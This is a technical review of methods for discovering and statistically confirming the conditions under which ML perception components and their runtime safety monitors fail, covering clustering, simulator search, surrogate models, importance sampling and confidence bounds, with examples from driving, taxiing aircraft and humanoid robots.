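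The rules in this study describe where the detector fails. Nobody looked for the conditions in which the fuzzy monitor misses errors. It missed 96% of them, which is plenty of data for a second set of rules describing where the monitor fails.

### Clustering failures without recorded conditions

Images from real cameras often come with no record of the lighting or the angle of a face. Clustering methods group the failure images by similarity, and an engineer then works out what each group has in common.

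HUDD calculates how much each neuron in one layer contributed to the network's wrong output, and groups images with similar patterns. This requires access to the network's internals. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes SAFE, a method that works without that access. SAFE passes each failure image through VGG16, a general image network trained on a large public collection, and describes the image by 512 of VGG16's internal values, compressed to 256. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then joins images with similar values. DBSCAN sets aside most images with too few neighbours as noise, so SAFE can miss a rare kind of failure.

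Attaoui and colleagues tested both methods on six networks, which detect gaze direction, closed eyes, head pose, facial landmarks, eyeglasses and traffic signs. Some of these networks belong to systems that watch a driver, but this report counts them as monitored components because they do not check another system's behaviour. The head-pose network got 1,580 of 2,825 test images wrong, and SAFE sorted these failures into 20 clusters. In one cluster, the head was turned so far that an eye was hidden. Inspecting five images per cluster requires looking at 100 images instead of 1,580.

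To check whether the clusters made sense, the researchers used simulated images with known parameters. They counted a cluster as explanatory if it at least halved the variance of some suspect parameter and that parameter's average in the cluster was near a value likely to cause errors, such as the border between two gaze directions. For closed eyes, 100% of SAFE's clusters passed in a typical run, compared with 57% of HUDD's. For gaze and head pose, the two methods were almost equal, with 86% to 90% of clusters passing. The test is lenient because only one of several parameters has to meet both conditions.

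A larger problem is that these clusters contain only failures. Suppose 60 failure images show a head turned to the left. If the test set contains 80 images of heads turned left, the network fails on 75% of them. If it contains 3,000, the network fails on 2% of them, and the direction of the head may be irrelevant. To find out, engineers have to count the successes that match the same description.

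### From clusters to simulator settings

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, developed SEDE, which turns clusters of real images into ranges of simulator parameters. It starts from HUDD's clusters and runs three evolutionary searches for each one:

1. The first generates varied simulated images that resemble the cluster, judging by the network's internal response.
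2. The second looks for similar images on which the network fails.
3. The third looks for images as close as possible to those failures on which the network is right.

The third search supplies the successes that clustering lacks. A rule learner called PART then looks for parameter values that separate the failures from the successes. Fahmy and colleagues give an example for head pose, here in words:

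```
if the head is turned more than 50.34°             -> error
else if it is turned less than 13.34°              -> correct
else if it is tilted over 60° and turned over 30°  -> error
else if it is tilted 60° or less                   -> correct
else                                               -> error
```

Each line applies only if no earlier line applies. A reader who used the fourth line alone would wrongly predict success for an upright head turned by 55°.

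SEDE was tried on three monitored components, two networks for head pose and one for facial landmarks. Accuracy fell by up to 80% in the conditions that SEDE's rules describe. The real head-pose images used for testing all showed the same person, so some clusters may reflect that person's face.

The searches took about 80 hours per cluster with a simple simulator that needs 20 seconds per image, and 400 hours per cluster with a more realistic one. Searching eleven clusters one after another at 400 hours each would take six months. SEDE also can't describe a cause that the simulator doesn't model. If real failures come from reflections on glasses and the simulator has no glasses, the search can only return the closest condition that the simulator can produce.

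None of this is necessary when the failures come from a simulator, because its parameters are already known. For example, *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (2020) used ordinary regression trees to relate a facial key-point network's errors to head posture.

### Slices and the people who read them

Slice discovery methods group successes and failures together. They typically convert every image into features, group similar images and rank the groups by error rate. Some then use a model trained on images with captions to propose a description for a group, such as "wet roads".

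The description of a group can be wrong even when the component does have a high error rate on that group. Suppose a group of 50 images has a 60% error rate and the description "wet roads", but the component fails on only 8% of all 1,000 wet-road images. The cause is something narrower, perhaps reflected headlights. Engineers should measure the error rate on new images that match the description, because people will act on it.

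People can also misread a group. Attaoui and colleagues tested this with 19 PhD students at two universities. Each student saw three random samples of 5, 10 and 15 images from SAFE's clusters, and chose from a list of descriptions what the images in each sample had in common. They answered correctly 89% of the time with 5 images, 84% with 10 and 74% with 15. The decline could be due to chance, but the researchers suggest that larger samples are more tiring and more likely to include images that don't fit.

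The students got 17 of 19 answers correct with five images, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 99%. Their task was also easier than an engineer's, because the list gave them the possible answers. The study did not test whether they could predict new failures, which is what a pilot or driver needs a description for. A stricter study would test how well people predict which new images the component will fail on, with and without seeing the clusters.

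Practical use provides some evidence too. Eberlein and colleagues say that engineers at Facebook used MMD to trace many errors by a bug-finding model to long crash reports from iPhones, then reduced the errors by giving the model better features.

### From component errors to monitor misses

These methods are easy to apply to monitors because most need only a label for each case. Engineers can replace the label "the detector was wrong" with "the monitor missed a danger". The successes must then be the dangers that the monitor caught. If engineers also count all the safe cases as successes, the rules may describe where danger is common rather than where the monitor misses it.

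The published rules do not carry over, because the component and its monitor can fail under different conditions. Suppose a detector is wrong on 87% of nearby cars and its monitor catches 95% of those errors. On distant cars, the detector is wrong 30% of the time and the monitor catches half of the errors. The monitor therefore misses errors on 4% of nearby cars and 15% of distant ones, so its failure region is the distant cars, even though the detector's is the nearby ones.

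For monitors that forecast danger from several seconds of data, engineers would also have to cluster features of the whole period instead of single images, because two misses may end with similar images but have very different histories. HUDD's approach also works only on neural networks, and many monitors are simple threshold checks.

The main obstacle is that a good monitor often has too few known failures to show where it fails, so engineers have to find more first. In Kim and colleagues' first scene, the detector failed on about 330 of 950 images. A monitor that caught 98% of those errors would miss about seven. SAFE's settings for head pose required nine images to form a dense group, so it would probably treat all seven misses as noise. At its most cautious setting, the taxiing monitor missed only 17 dangerous windows in its whole test, and some of those probably came from the same run.

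## Searching for failures and their boundaries

Suppose a monitor misses a danger in one of every 500 scenarios. At 200 seconds per run, random sampling would take about 28 hours of simulated time to find one miss and 35 days to find 30. Adaptive search reduces this time by using the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenarios.

A simple version of this search starts from near misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that tests driving systems this way. It takes a run without a collision and looks for moments when another road user came close to the car's path. It cuts out a short piece of the run around each moment, changes the other vehicle's model or steering, and runs the piece again. Foresee exposed 129% more failures than choosing the moments at random did, and was 2.5 times faster.

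For the taxiing monitor, the equivalent of a near miss is a correct warning in which the pessimistic forecast only just crossed the 5-metre limit. A small change to that scenario is more likely to stop the monitor from warning when it should than a similar change to a scenario in which the forecast was far over the limit.

### Evolving scenarios and component behaviours together

Whether an object detector's error endangers the car depends on the scenario. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) developed MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope) to find combinations of detector behaviour and scenario near the border between safe and unsafe. They tested it on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The car had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in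 front.

MLCSHE feeds artificial detector output to the rest of the driving software instead of testing the car's real detector. Seven parameters describe the scenario, including the weather, the time of day and the density of pedestrians. Eleven more describe each artificial object: its label, the times when it appears and disappears, and the four edges of its bounding box at both times. The box moves in a straight line in between, because boxes jumped around unrealistically when the search could place them freely at every moment. A scenario combined with two objects has 29 parameters.

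A standard genetic algorithm treats each combination as one individual, and improves a population of them by recombining and altering the best. MLCSHE instead keeps one population of scenarios and another of detector behaviours:

1. Draw ten scenarios and ten behaviours at random.
2. Pair scenarios with behaviours and simulate the pairs. The first round runs all 100 possible pairs.
3. Score each pair by how close it is to the boundary.
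4. Give each scenario and each behaviour the best score of any pair that included it.
5. Keep up to three members of each population as partners for the next round. One is the best scorer, and the others are random choices that differ enough from those already kept.
6. Recombine and alter the good scorers to create new scenarios and behaviours, and return to step 2 until the simulation budget runs out.
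7. Report the pairs that are close to the boundary and sufficiently different from one another.

The boundary is a matter of probability, because CARLA moves pedestrians at random and similar inputs can lead to different outcomes. In the experiment, it lies where 90% of similar combinations are safe and 10% are unsafe. To score a pair, MLCSHE takes all the simulated pairs within a set distance of it, calculates the share that were unsafe, and puts a confidence interval from L to U around that share. The score is

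max(|U − 0.1|, |L − 0.1|) / 0.9

and lower is better. If 2 of 20 neighbours are unsafe, the 95% interval runs from 3% to 30% and the score is 0.22. If 20 of 200 are unsafe, the interval runs from 7% to 15% and the score is 0.05. The second pair looks closer to the boundary only because the search has more evidence about it.

### MLCSHE against random search and a genetic algorithm

Each method had a budget of 1,300 simulations of about five minutes, and the researchers repeated each search ten times. These are the average numbers of boundary pairs that differed from one another by more than 10% of the maximum possible distance:

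| Score below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

At a limit of 0.10, MLCSHE found 2.5 times as many pairs as the genetic algorithm. It was still finding new ones when the budget ran out, while the genetic algorithm levelled off early. At 0.05 the two were equal, and at 0.03 only the genetic algorithm found any.

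The score's dependence on neighbours explains much of this pattern. A pair needs at least 35 simulated neighbours to score below 0.10, and more than 450 to score below 0.03. The genetic algorithm could reach 0.03 because it concentrated its runs in a few places. Random search spreads its runs across 29 dimensions, so few of its pairs have 35 neighbours, and it would score badly even if many of its pairs lay on the boundary. The 0.20 limit is too loose, since a pair can meet it with ten safe neighbours and no unsafe ones. Some of the 315 pairs may therefore be far from any hazard.

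Tuning could also explain part of MLCSHE's lead. Sharifi and colleagues tuned MLCSHE's settings on two benchmark problems, but gave the genetic algorithm recommended values from the literature.

### Pointing the search at the monitor

MLCSHE finds combinations of scenarios and detector outputs that would endanger the car, whether or not any real detector would produce those outputs. This is meant to help engineers build a monitor that remains useful when they retrain or replace the detector it monitors. MLCSHE lists these combinations rather than producing rules, and the list does not show which dangers an existing monitor would miss.

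To search for those misses, engineers could run the monitor in every simulation and redefine an unsafe pair as one in which the car violates its requirement without a timely warning. The error limit τ would replace the 10% threshold, and the calculation would exclude neighbours in which no danger arose. If only one run in ten is dangerous, collecting 35 useful neighbours takes about 350 runs, so the search would need many more simulations or a less demanding score.

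The detector's output should then come from the real detector. Otherwise the search could make the monitor fail using detector errors that never occur in practice. Using the real detector removes the second population, unless engineers replace it with something that varies separately from the scenario, such as camera faults.

### Surrogate models and SYSAI

Engineers can choose new scenarios with a surrogate instead of breeding them from old ones. A surrogate is a fast statistical model trained to predict a simulation's result from its parameters and to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. After each simulation, the search updates the surrogate, uses it to evaluate many candidate scenarios, and simulates the one expected to reveal the most about the boundary.

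SYSAI, a NASA tool, works in this way. Yuning He, in *Analyzing high-dimensional thresholds for fault detection and diagnosis using active learning*, describes the method behind it. The boundary lies where the predicted chance of success is 0.5. Choosing the scenario with the most uncertain prediction would waste runs in sparsely tested areas far from the boundary, so the method gives each candidate an "improvement":

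I = ε² − min((y − 0.5)², ε²), with ε = ασ

Here y is the uncertain prediction, σ is its standard deviation and α is a constant. The improvement I is zero if y is more than ε from the boundary and greatest if y is on it. The search averages I over the possible values of y and picks the candidate with the highest average.

With α = 2, a scenario with a predicted success chance of 0.5 and a σ of 0.2 scores 0.123. A scenario at 0.9 with the same σ scores 0.044, and one at 0.5 with a σ of 0.05 scores 0.008. The search therefore ranks an uncertain scenario some way from the predicted boundary above one on the boundary with little uncertainty.

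SYSAI's surrogate is a set of regression trees that change as new results arrive, and disagreement between the trees indicates the uncertainty in their predictions. The tool can then fit shapes such as ellipses to the boundary. These shapes fit slanted or curved edges better than the boxes an ordinary tree produces.

*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, applies SYSAI to an aircraft that taxis by camera. To imitate dirt on the lens, they placed a small black square in the image, and the search varied its position. The square did little harm in most positions, but near the horizon or the front wheel it sent the aircraft far off the centreline. In another experiment, which varied image brightness and contrast, one run failed because the simulated engine ran out of fuel, which was unrelated to the camera. Engineers should check for such cases,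 since a search that learns from failures will count them as real failures and sample around them.

The time of day also mattered. The network had learned from images taken at 9:00, and its success rate fell sharply after 13:00, when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. A similar shadow might explain why the regression tree showed low afternoon scores for the taxiing monitor, although that study did not examine the cause. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* responds to the drop in success rate with a rule that allows taxiing only between 9:00 and 14:30. The paper places the drop at 14:00, so even by its own estimate the rule permits half an hour of poor performance.

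These experiments examine the component and the aircraft, while He and Schumann's *SYSAI for System Health Management* applies the search to a monitor, a simple rule-based system that diagnoses faults in an aircraft's electrical supply. They connect SYSAI to the simulated circuit and the diagnosis system together, so that it can search for conditions that produce missed faults or false alarms. Their worked example maps when a low-voltage alarm goes off, depending on the battery's initial voltage and how soon the system switches off some of the load. The runs cluster along a curved boundary, but the example does not count how often the alarm is wrong.

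For a learned monitor, engineers would replace the 0.5 in the formula with their error limit. If the limit is 10%, a region where the monitor misses 20% of dangers is unacceptable, but a search for the 0.5 boundary would classify it as a success.

### Missing a second failure region

A search that follows a boundary may never look for another one. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested this on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions. They compared three ways of choosing the next run, and then used all three in turn. Each search had 90 runs, and these are the averages over five repetitions:

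| The search samples | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the surrogate is uncertain | 4% | 4.4% |
| At the predicted boundary | 41% | 93.7% |
| Inside predicted failure regions | 71% | 21.7% |
| All three in turn | 30% | 3.6% |

The boundary search found many failures but badly misestimated the overall failure probability, which the researchers attribute to the search concentrating on a single region. Exploring uncertain areas estimated this probability almost as well as combining all three methods, but found far fewer failures to learn from.

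With 999 runs on the same problem, the combined method's estimate was off by 0.7%, compared with 17% to 27% for estimates from Latin hypercube, Sobol, grid and uniform random samples. All five samples trained the same kind of surrogate, so the difference comes from the choice of runs. The advantage was much smaller on a problem with three smooth failure regions, where a grid was off by 0.3%. All these problems have two parameters, and a surrogate needs many more runs to cover a space with ten.

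### Retraining a humanoid robot's monitor

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a search of this kind to improve a monitor as well as test it. A humanoid robot would fall over if it cut its power in an emergency, so it needs a fallback controller that brings it to a stable standing position. The monitor estimates whether such a stop would succeed from the robot's current state, and triggers the stop if the robot is about to enter a state from which it couldn't stop safely.

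The robot, a Unitree G1, takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and releases it. To label a state, the researchers start the fallback controller from that state in simulation. The state is unsafe if the robot falls or hits something. Their method, PRISM, starts with 715 labelled states from three runs of the task and trains a first monitor. Each round then works as follows:

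1. Record three new runs of the task.
2. Measure the monitor's errors on a fixed validation set, and use the largest errors to define its weak areas.
3. Sample states densely where the new runs pass through weak areas, and sparsely elsewhere.
4. Label those states, add them to the training data and retrain the monitor.

The definition of a weak area depends on the monitor's error, which is unknown for a new state until the simulation has labelled it. The paper does not explain how PRISM recognises states in weak areas before the simulation labels them.

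For comparison, the researchers trained monitors on states sampled evenly from the runs. In the table below, misses are "false-safe" errors, in which the monitor classifies an unsafe state as safe. The last three rows use states recorded on the real robot, with five unseen runs for testing.

| Sampling | Task runs | Labelled states | Unsafe states missed | False alarms on safe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
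| PRISM, simulation | 54 | 7,339 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Even, simulation | 30 | 7,212 | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Even, simulation | 54 | 12,564 | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| PRISM, real robot | 33 | 4,099 | 5.9% | 30.0% |
| Even, real robot | 20 | 4,169 | 11.3% | 17.8% |
| Even, real robot | 33 | 6,820 | 6.7% | 22.7% |

In simulation, PRISM missed 44% fewer unsafe states than sampling evenly with about the same number of labels. It came close to the monitor trained on all 54 runs while using 42% fewer labels, which matters because each label requires a simulated emergency stop.

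The comparison cannot separate the effect of targeting weak areas from the effect of more varied data, because PRISM's states came from 54 runs and the equal-budget baseline's from only 30. A fair baseline would spread about 7,300 labels evenly over all 54 runs. PRISM's data also contained no more unsafe states than the evenly sampled data (27% against 28–29%), although the stated aim was to concentrate on rare, critical states.

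The improvement over the rounds was also uneven. The monitor missed 30.0% of unsafe states at the start, 22.8% after 13 rounds and 12.1% after 17. At round 13 it was no better than the baseline with 30 runs, though it had used fewer labels. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to tell how much of the drop after round 13 is due to chance.

On the real robot's data, PRISM had the fewest misses but raised false alarms on 30% of safe states. Changing only the warning threshold can produce the same trade-off. In a separate simulation test, Sun and colleagues reduced misses from 18.5% to 0.6% this way, while false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.0%. PRISM may therefore have produced a more cautious monitor rather than a more accurate one. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the monitors' misses with thresholds set to give the same false alarm rate.

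The search also can only find weaknesses in the conditions it samples. When the researchers increased the friction of the simulated floor, a monitor trained under normal conditions missed 25% of unsafe states, up from 11%. The robot's feet no longer slipped slightly as it stopped, so it tripped in ways that the training data did not contain.

### Why the share of failures found is not the failure rate

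An adaptive search seeks out failures, so its runs fail much more often than the system would in operation. Moss and colleagues applied their method to a network that detects runways from an approaching aircraft, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network failed in 571 of 999 runs, or 57%, but the researchers estimated its failure probability in operation at 0.58%. The same number of runs, sampled according to how often conditions occur in operation, would have found about six failures.

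As with an even sample, weighting can correct for this, but only if engineers know how likely the search was to choose each scenario. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real operation and q(x) its probability in the search. Let e(x) be the monitor's error there. The average error in operation is

Σ p(x) e(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × e(x) over scenarios drawn from q. Engineers can therefore multiply each result from the search by p(x)/q(x) and average the products, a method called importance sampling.

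In the running example, cloudy afternoons account for 4% of dangerous cases, and the monitor misses 40% of the dangers there and 0.4% elsewhere. Suppose a search takes 80% of its 5,000 dangerous cases from cloudy afternoons:

| | Cloudy afternoons | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share in operation, p | 4% | 96% |
| Share in the search, q | 80% | 20% |
| Weight, p/q | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous cases | 4,000 | 1,000 |
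| Misses | 1,600 | 4 |
| Weighted misses | 80 | 19.2 |

The monitor misses 1,604 of the 5,000 dangers, or 32%. After weighting, the misses add up to 99.2, which gives the correct rate of 2.0%.

The search finds 16 times as many misses as exposure sampling would, but both estimate the overall miss rate with a standard error of about 0.19 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty in the search's estimate comes from the four misses in other conditions, each of which counts 96 times as much as a miss on a cloudy afternoon. The best split for estimating the overall rate would take only 24% of the cases from cloudy afternoons and would reduce the standard error to 0.11 points.

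The same correction applies to the miss rate within a failure region. A boundary search places most of its runs near the edge, so their unweighted average can understate the miss rate in the interior.

### When the search rarely or never samples a condition

The formula works only if q(x) is above zero wherever the monitor can fail in operation. Suppose the search samples only cloudy afternoons. Their weight is 0.04, so the estimated miss rate is 0.04 × 40%, or 1.6%. If the monitor missed 5% of dangers in all other conditions, the true rate would be 6.4%, but the estimate would still be 1.6%, and the search's results would not reveal the error.

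A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. It is useful when engineers know p and q only up to a constant factor. Here it would give a miss rate of 40%, because all the weights are equal and cancel out.

A very small q causes a different problem. Suppose only 5 of the 5,000 cases come from other conditions, each with a weight of 960. The monitor has a 98% chance of catching all five dangers. The estimate is then about 1.6%, with a calculated standard error of only 0.03 percentage points, which makes it look far more reliable than it is. If the monitor misses one of the five, the estimate jumps to about 21%.

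Engineers can prevent such extreme weights by drawing a fixed share β of the runs according to exposure. Then q(x) is at least β × p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/β. If one run in five is drawn by exposure, the largest possible weight is 5. PRISM's mixture of ordinary and weak-area states has this form, although Sun and colleagues use it to train the monitor rather than to estimate its failure rate.

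MLCSHE breeds new scenarios from earlier ones, and SYSAI picks the candidate with the highest score. Neither draws scenarios from a known distribution, so there is no q(x) to divide by. Moss and colleagues had the same difficulty with the runway detector. They used the finished surrogate to predict success or failure at 250,000 points on a grid, and weighted each prediction by that point's exposure. This takes little computing time with two parameters, but the number of grid points grows too quickly to use the method with many. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the surrogate, which cannot account for a failure region that the search never found. It is simpler to use the search to find failures and to estimate their rate from a separate random sample drawn by exposure.

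All these estimates also depend on p(x), which engineers often have to guess. Moss and colleagues assumed that the angle of approach follows a bell curve centred on 3 degrees, and they recommend learning the distribution from flight data.

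## Testing whether a discovered region is real

A tree or a search always returns a worst region, even when the monitor is equally good everywhere, because misses fall unevenly by chance. Engineers therefore need to test whether a discovered region is real before they warn pilots about it or retrain the monitor.

### Why the worst region looks worse than it is

Take a monitor that misses 5% of dangers in every condition. Engineers divide the scenario space into 40 regions with 50 dangerous cases each, and set an error limit of 10%. A region exceeds the limit if it has six or more misses, and any single region has only a 3.8% chance of that. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is

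1 − (1 − 0.038)⁴⁰ = 79%

If a monitor's true miss rate is 5% in each of 40 regions, and each region is tested on 50 cases, the worst region will show a miss rate of 12.6% on average, two and a half times the true rate. A significance test that ignores the other 39 regions doesn't correct for this. Seven misses in a region chosen beforehand would be strong evidence against a 5% miss rate, since the probability of seven or more is 1.2%. But the probability that at least one of the 40 regions has seven or more is 38%.

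A regression tree considers thousands of possible splits, so it has many more chances to find a group that looks bad by chance. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) generated 200 data points with 20 variables that had no influence on the outcome, split the data once with a regression tree, and calculated an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the average outcome on the side where it was higher. The interval contained the true average in only 36% of 2,000 repetitions. When they instead picked the highest of 100 equally good candidates, the interval contained the true average less than 1% of the time.

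The error shrinks when the region is real. With a true difference of four standard deviations, the tree's interval contained the true value 91% of the time, because the tree picked almost the same region in every repetition. Ordinary intervals are therefore least reliable when the region is spurious. The taxiing study's three rules have this weakness too, since the study used the same scenarios to find the rules and to score them.

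### Confirming a rule on new scenarios

The remedy is to test the rule on data that had no part in choosing it:

1. Find candidate rules on one sample of scenarios.
2. Freeze each rule, including its thresholds, the error limit and the definition of a miss.
3. Draw new scenarios inside each region, following exposure there, and others outside all of them.
4. Run the monitor and compare the miss rates, with a confidence interval for each.
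5. Make the intervals stricter to allow for the number of rules tested.

The Bonferroni correction, the usual one for the last step, divides the accepted risk of error by the number of rules. With three rules and a 5% risk, each rule gets 1.7%, so each needs a 98.3% bound. Only the rules tested on the new scenarios count, because the new results had no influence on the thousands of splits that the tree tried earlier.

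In this invented example, engineers test three rules on 100 new dangerous cases each, with an error limit of 10%. The last two columns show the lowest miss rate compatible with the new cases.

| Rule | First sample | New cases | 95% lower bound | Corrected for three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy afternoon | 20 of 45 (44%) | 38 of 100 | 30% | 28% |
| Start far left of the line | 9 of 42 (21%) | 17 of 100 | 11.1% | 9.8% |
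| Steep heading in the morning | 7 of 40 (18%) | 5 of 100 | 2.0% | 1.5% |

All three miss rates fell on new data, as expected from selection effects. The first rule clearly describes a failure region. The second rule's corrected bound falls just short of the engineers' 10% limit. If the monitor missed 8 of 400 dangers outside the regions, or 2%, then it is almost certainly worse on the far left than elsewhere, but the engineers have not shown that its miss rate there exceeds their limit. A further sample of 400 cases with the same 17% miss rate would show this, with a corrected bound of about 13%. They should fix the size of that sample in advance, because adding cases until the bound passes 10% would reintroduce the selection problem.

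The test failed to confirm the third rule, but the rule could still be real, because five misses in 100 are compatible with a miss rate slightly above 10%.

Engineers who can't run new scenarios can split the existing ones into a discovery set and a test set, keeping all the windows from one run in the same set. This leaves less data for finding regions. In a second simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, the tree found the true regions less accurately when it had fewer data points, and some regions contained no test data. Engineers with a simulator can instead draw as many cases as they need inside the frozen region.

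Some methods use the same data to find a region and to test it. *Tree-Values* (2021) calculates confidence intervals for a tree's regions that account for how the tree chose them. These intervals are valid, but can be extremely wide when another split was nearly as good. A Bonferroni correction over every candidate is simpler, but its guarantee holds only on average over all selections. In a test by Neufeld and colleagues where one candidate was truly the best, corrected 90% intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a wrong candidate ranked first by chance.

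Testing on held-out data can also show where a discovery method does badly. *FALCON-Discover* (2026) looks for regions in which a classifier is confident but wrong. On held-out data, it beat the best earlier method on six of seven datasets, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.53 on one. It did worse on the seventh, with an AUC of 0.70 against 0.74. Its published intervals come from repeated runs on the same held-out splits, so they don't show how much the results would vary with new data.

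### What zero misses can show

A region without any misses can still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all of 50 independent dangers is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

A monitor that misses one danger in 17 would pass such a test about one time in twenty. For n dangers without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 10% requires 29 dangers without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% requires 299. If half of all runs contain a danger, collecting 299 dangers would take about 33 hours of simulated time.

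When there are some misses, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, the miss rate at which that many misses or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. The bound is called exact because, if the cases are independent, its confidence never falls below the stated level. *COIN* (2025) uses it to limit the error rate of question-answering models.

### Twenty-nine warnings for thirty-one failures

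Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor called FAME on a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. Engineers write FAME's rules by hand, so it is not a learned monitor, but the same statistics apply. Its rule requires the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, with confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of frames.

The researchers ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and FAME warned in 29 of them. FAME raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

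| Result | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that drew a warning | 29 of 31 (93.5%) | 78.6% to 99.2% |
| Ordinary runs with a false alarm | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% |

Yang and Wang report the interval for false alarms but not the much wider one for missed failures. FAME could be missing anywhere from one failure in a hundred to one in five. The false alarm rate could be as high as one drive in 28, and it was measured only in easy conditions. Yang and Wang give no false alarm count for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement, where false alarms seem more likely.

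The intervals also treat the 31 failures as independent draws from a fixed mix of conditions. But both misses happened because the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and FAME had no rule against that. FAME may miss nearly every such failure, and its overall recall would then depend mainly on how often they occur. The researchers built the scenarios to be difficult, so the share of such failures in real traffic is unknown.

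Mislabelled pedestrians are a candidate failure region, discovered from two cases. Even if someone had named the region beforehand, two misses in two cases would show only that the miss rate there is above 22%. A proper test would generate new scenarios in which the detector mislabels a pedestrian and count the monitor's warnings. Yang and Wang propose a new rule for these cases, but it depends on whether the object is truly a pedestrian. That information is available in the simulator but not in a car on the road, so the monitor would need a second sensor or detector to apply the rule.

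Two features of the study may also make the result look better than it is. A run counted as a failure only if it broke the requirement that FAME checks, so other kinds of danger were not counted. The researchers also tuned the thresholds on both ordinary and difficult data, and the article does not say whether those scenarios were separate from the 200 used in the test.

### When the tree changes with the data

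Rules can also change when the data change slightly. *Technical Note*, a paper on measuring the stability of classifiers, describes engineers who used decision trees to predict low yield in a factory. They were disturbed to get radically different trees from different batches of data from the same process.

This happens when two splits are almost equally good. Changing a few scenarios can reverse their order, which changes every later question. In the running example, time of day and cloud cover each explain one sixth of the variation in miss rate, so chance decides which comes first. Yet both trees end with a leaf for cloudy afternoons. It is therefore better to compare the trees' predictions or the scenarios in their leaves, because comparing their questions would make the trees look more different than they are. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) measures the average change in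 predictions after an update, while *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) compares whole trees and picks the most stable one from a collection.

To test a single failure rule, engineers can sample the original runs with replacement to make a new table of the same size, then fit the tree again. They measure the overlap between the old and new worst regions by dividing the share of scenarios in both by the share in at least one. The average overlap over a few hundred repetitions shows how stable the region is.

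If the original rule is "after 14:00 with more than 60% cloud", it covers 16% of an even sample between 8:00 and 18:00. A new rule of "after 13:30 with more than 65% cloud" covers 15.75%, and 14% of the sample meets both. The overlap is 14 / (16 + 15.75 − 14), or 79%, so the rules describe much the same region. If the new worst region were "starting heading between −10° and −7.5°", the overlap would be only 8%. *Using Decision Trees for Interpretable Supervised Clustering* (2023) used a similar measure on Titanic passenger data and found that its main region was 90–98% stable.

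A region that is stable under resampling may still be due to chance. Each resampled table contains about 63% of the original runs, so a chance cluster of misses in the original data tends to reappear. Resampling helps establish how far to trust the region's thresholds, but testing whether the monitor actually does worse there requires running it on new scenarios.

### Error bounds for each leaf

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposes attaching a tested error bound to every leaf of a decision tree. The wrapper surrounds a monitored component and needs no access to its internals. Its tree groups inputs by conditions such as rain, darkness or distance. Engineers then count the component's errors in each leaf, using separate calibration data that must represent real operation, and compute an upper bound on the leaf's error rate. During operation, the wrapper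 finds the leaf that the current input falls into and outputs that leaf's bound. The system can treat a high bound as a warning, so the wrapper is itself a monitor. To describe a monitor's failures instead, engineers would count the monitor's misses in each leaf.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes an uncertainty wrapper for a network that reads traffic signs. Its decision tree had up to eight levels of splits and at least 200 calibration images in every leaf. Each leaf had an upper bound on its error rate, calculated at 99.9% confidence. A leaf with 200 images and no errors gets a bound of 3.4%. The lowest bound was 0.72%, which requires at least 956 images. When the wrapper also used earlier images of the same sign, this bound applied to 66% of cases.

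The 99.9% applies to each leaf separately. Eight questions allow up to 256 leaves, and with that many, the chance that at least one bound is too low would be about 23%.

Dependence between images is a bigger problem. The calibration images came in series of ten that showed the same sign under similar conditions, and Groß and colleagues point out that errors within a series are strongly related. In the extreme case, where the network gets each series entirely right or entirely wrong, 200 images from 20 series count as 20 independent cases. The bound for a leaf without errors would then rise from 3.4% to 29%. The wrapper's estimates were not overconfident on the test data, which suggests that the real effect was much smaller.

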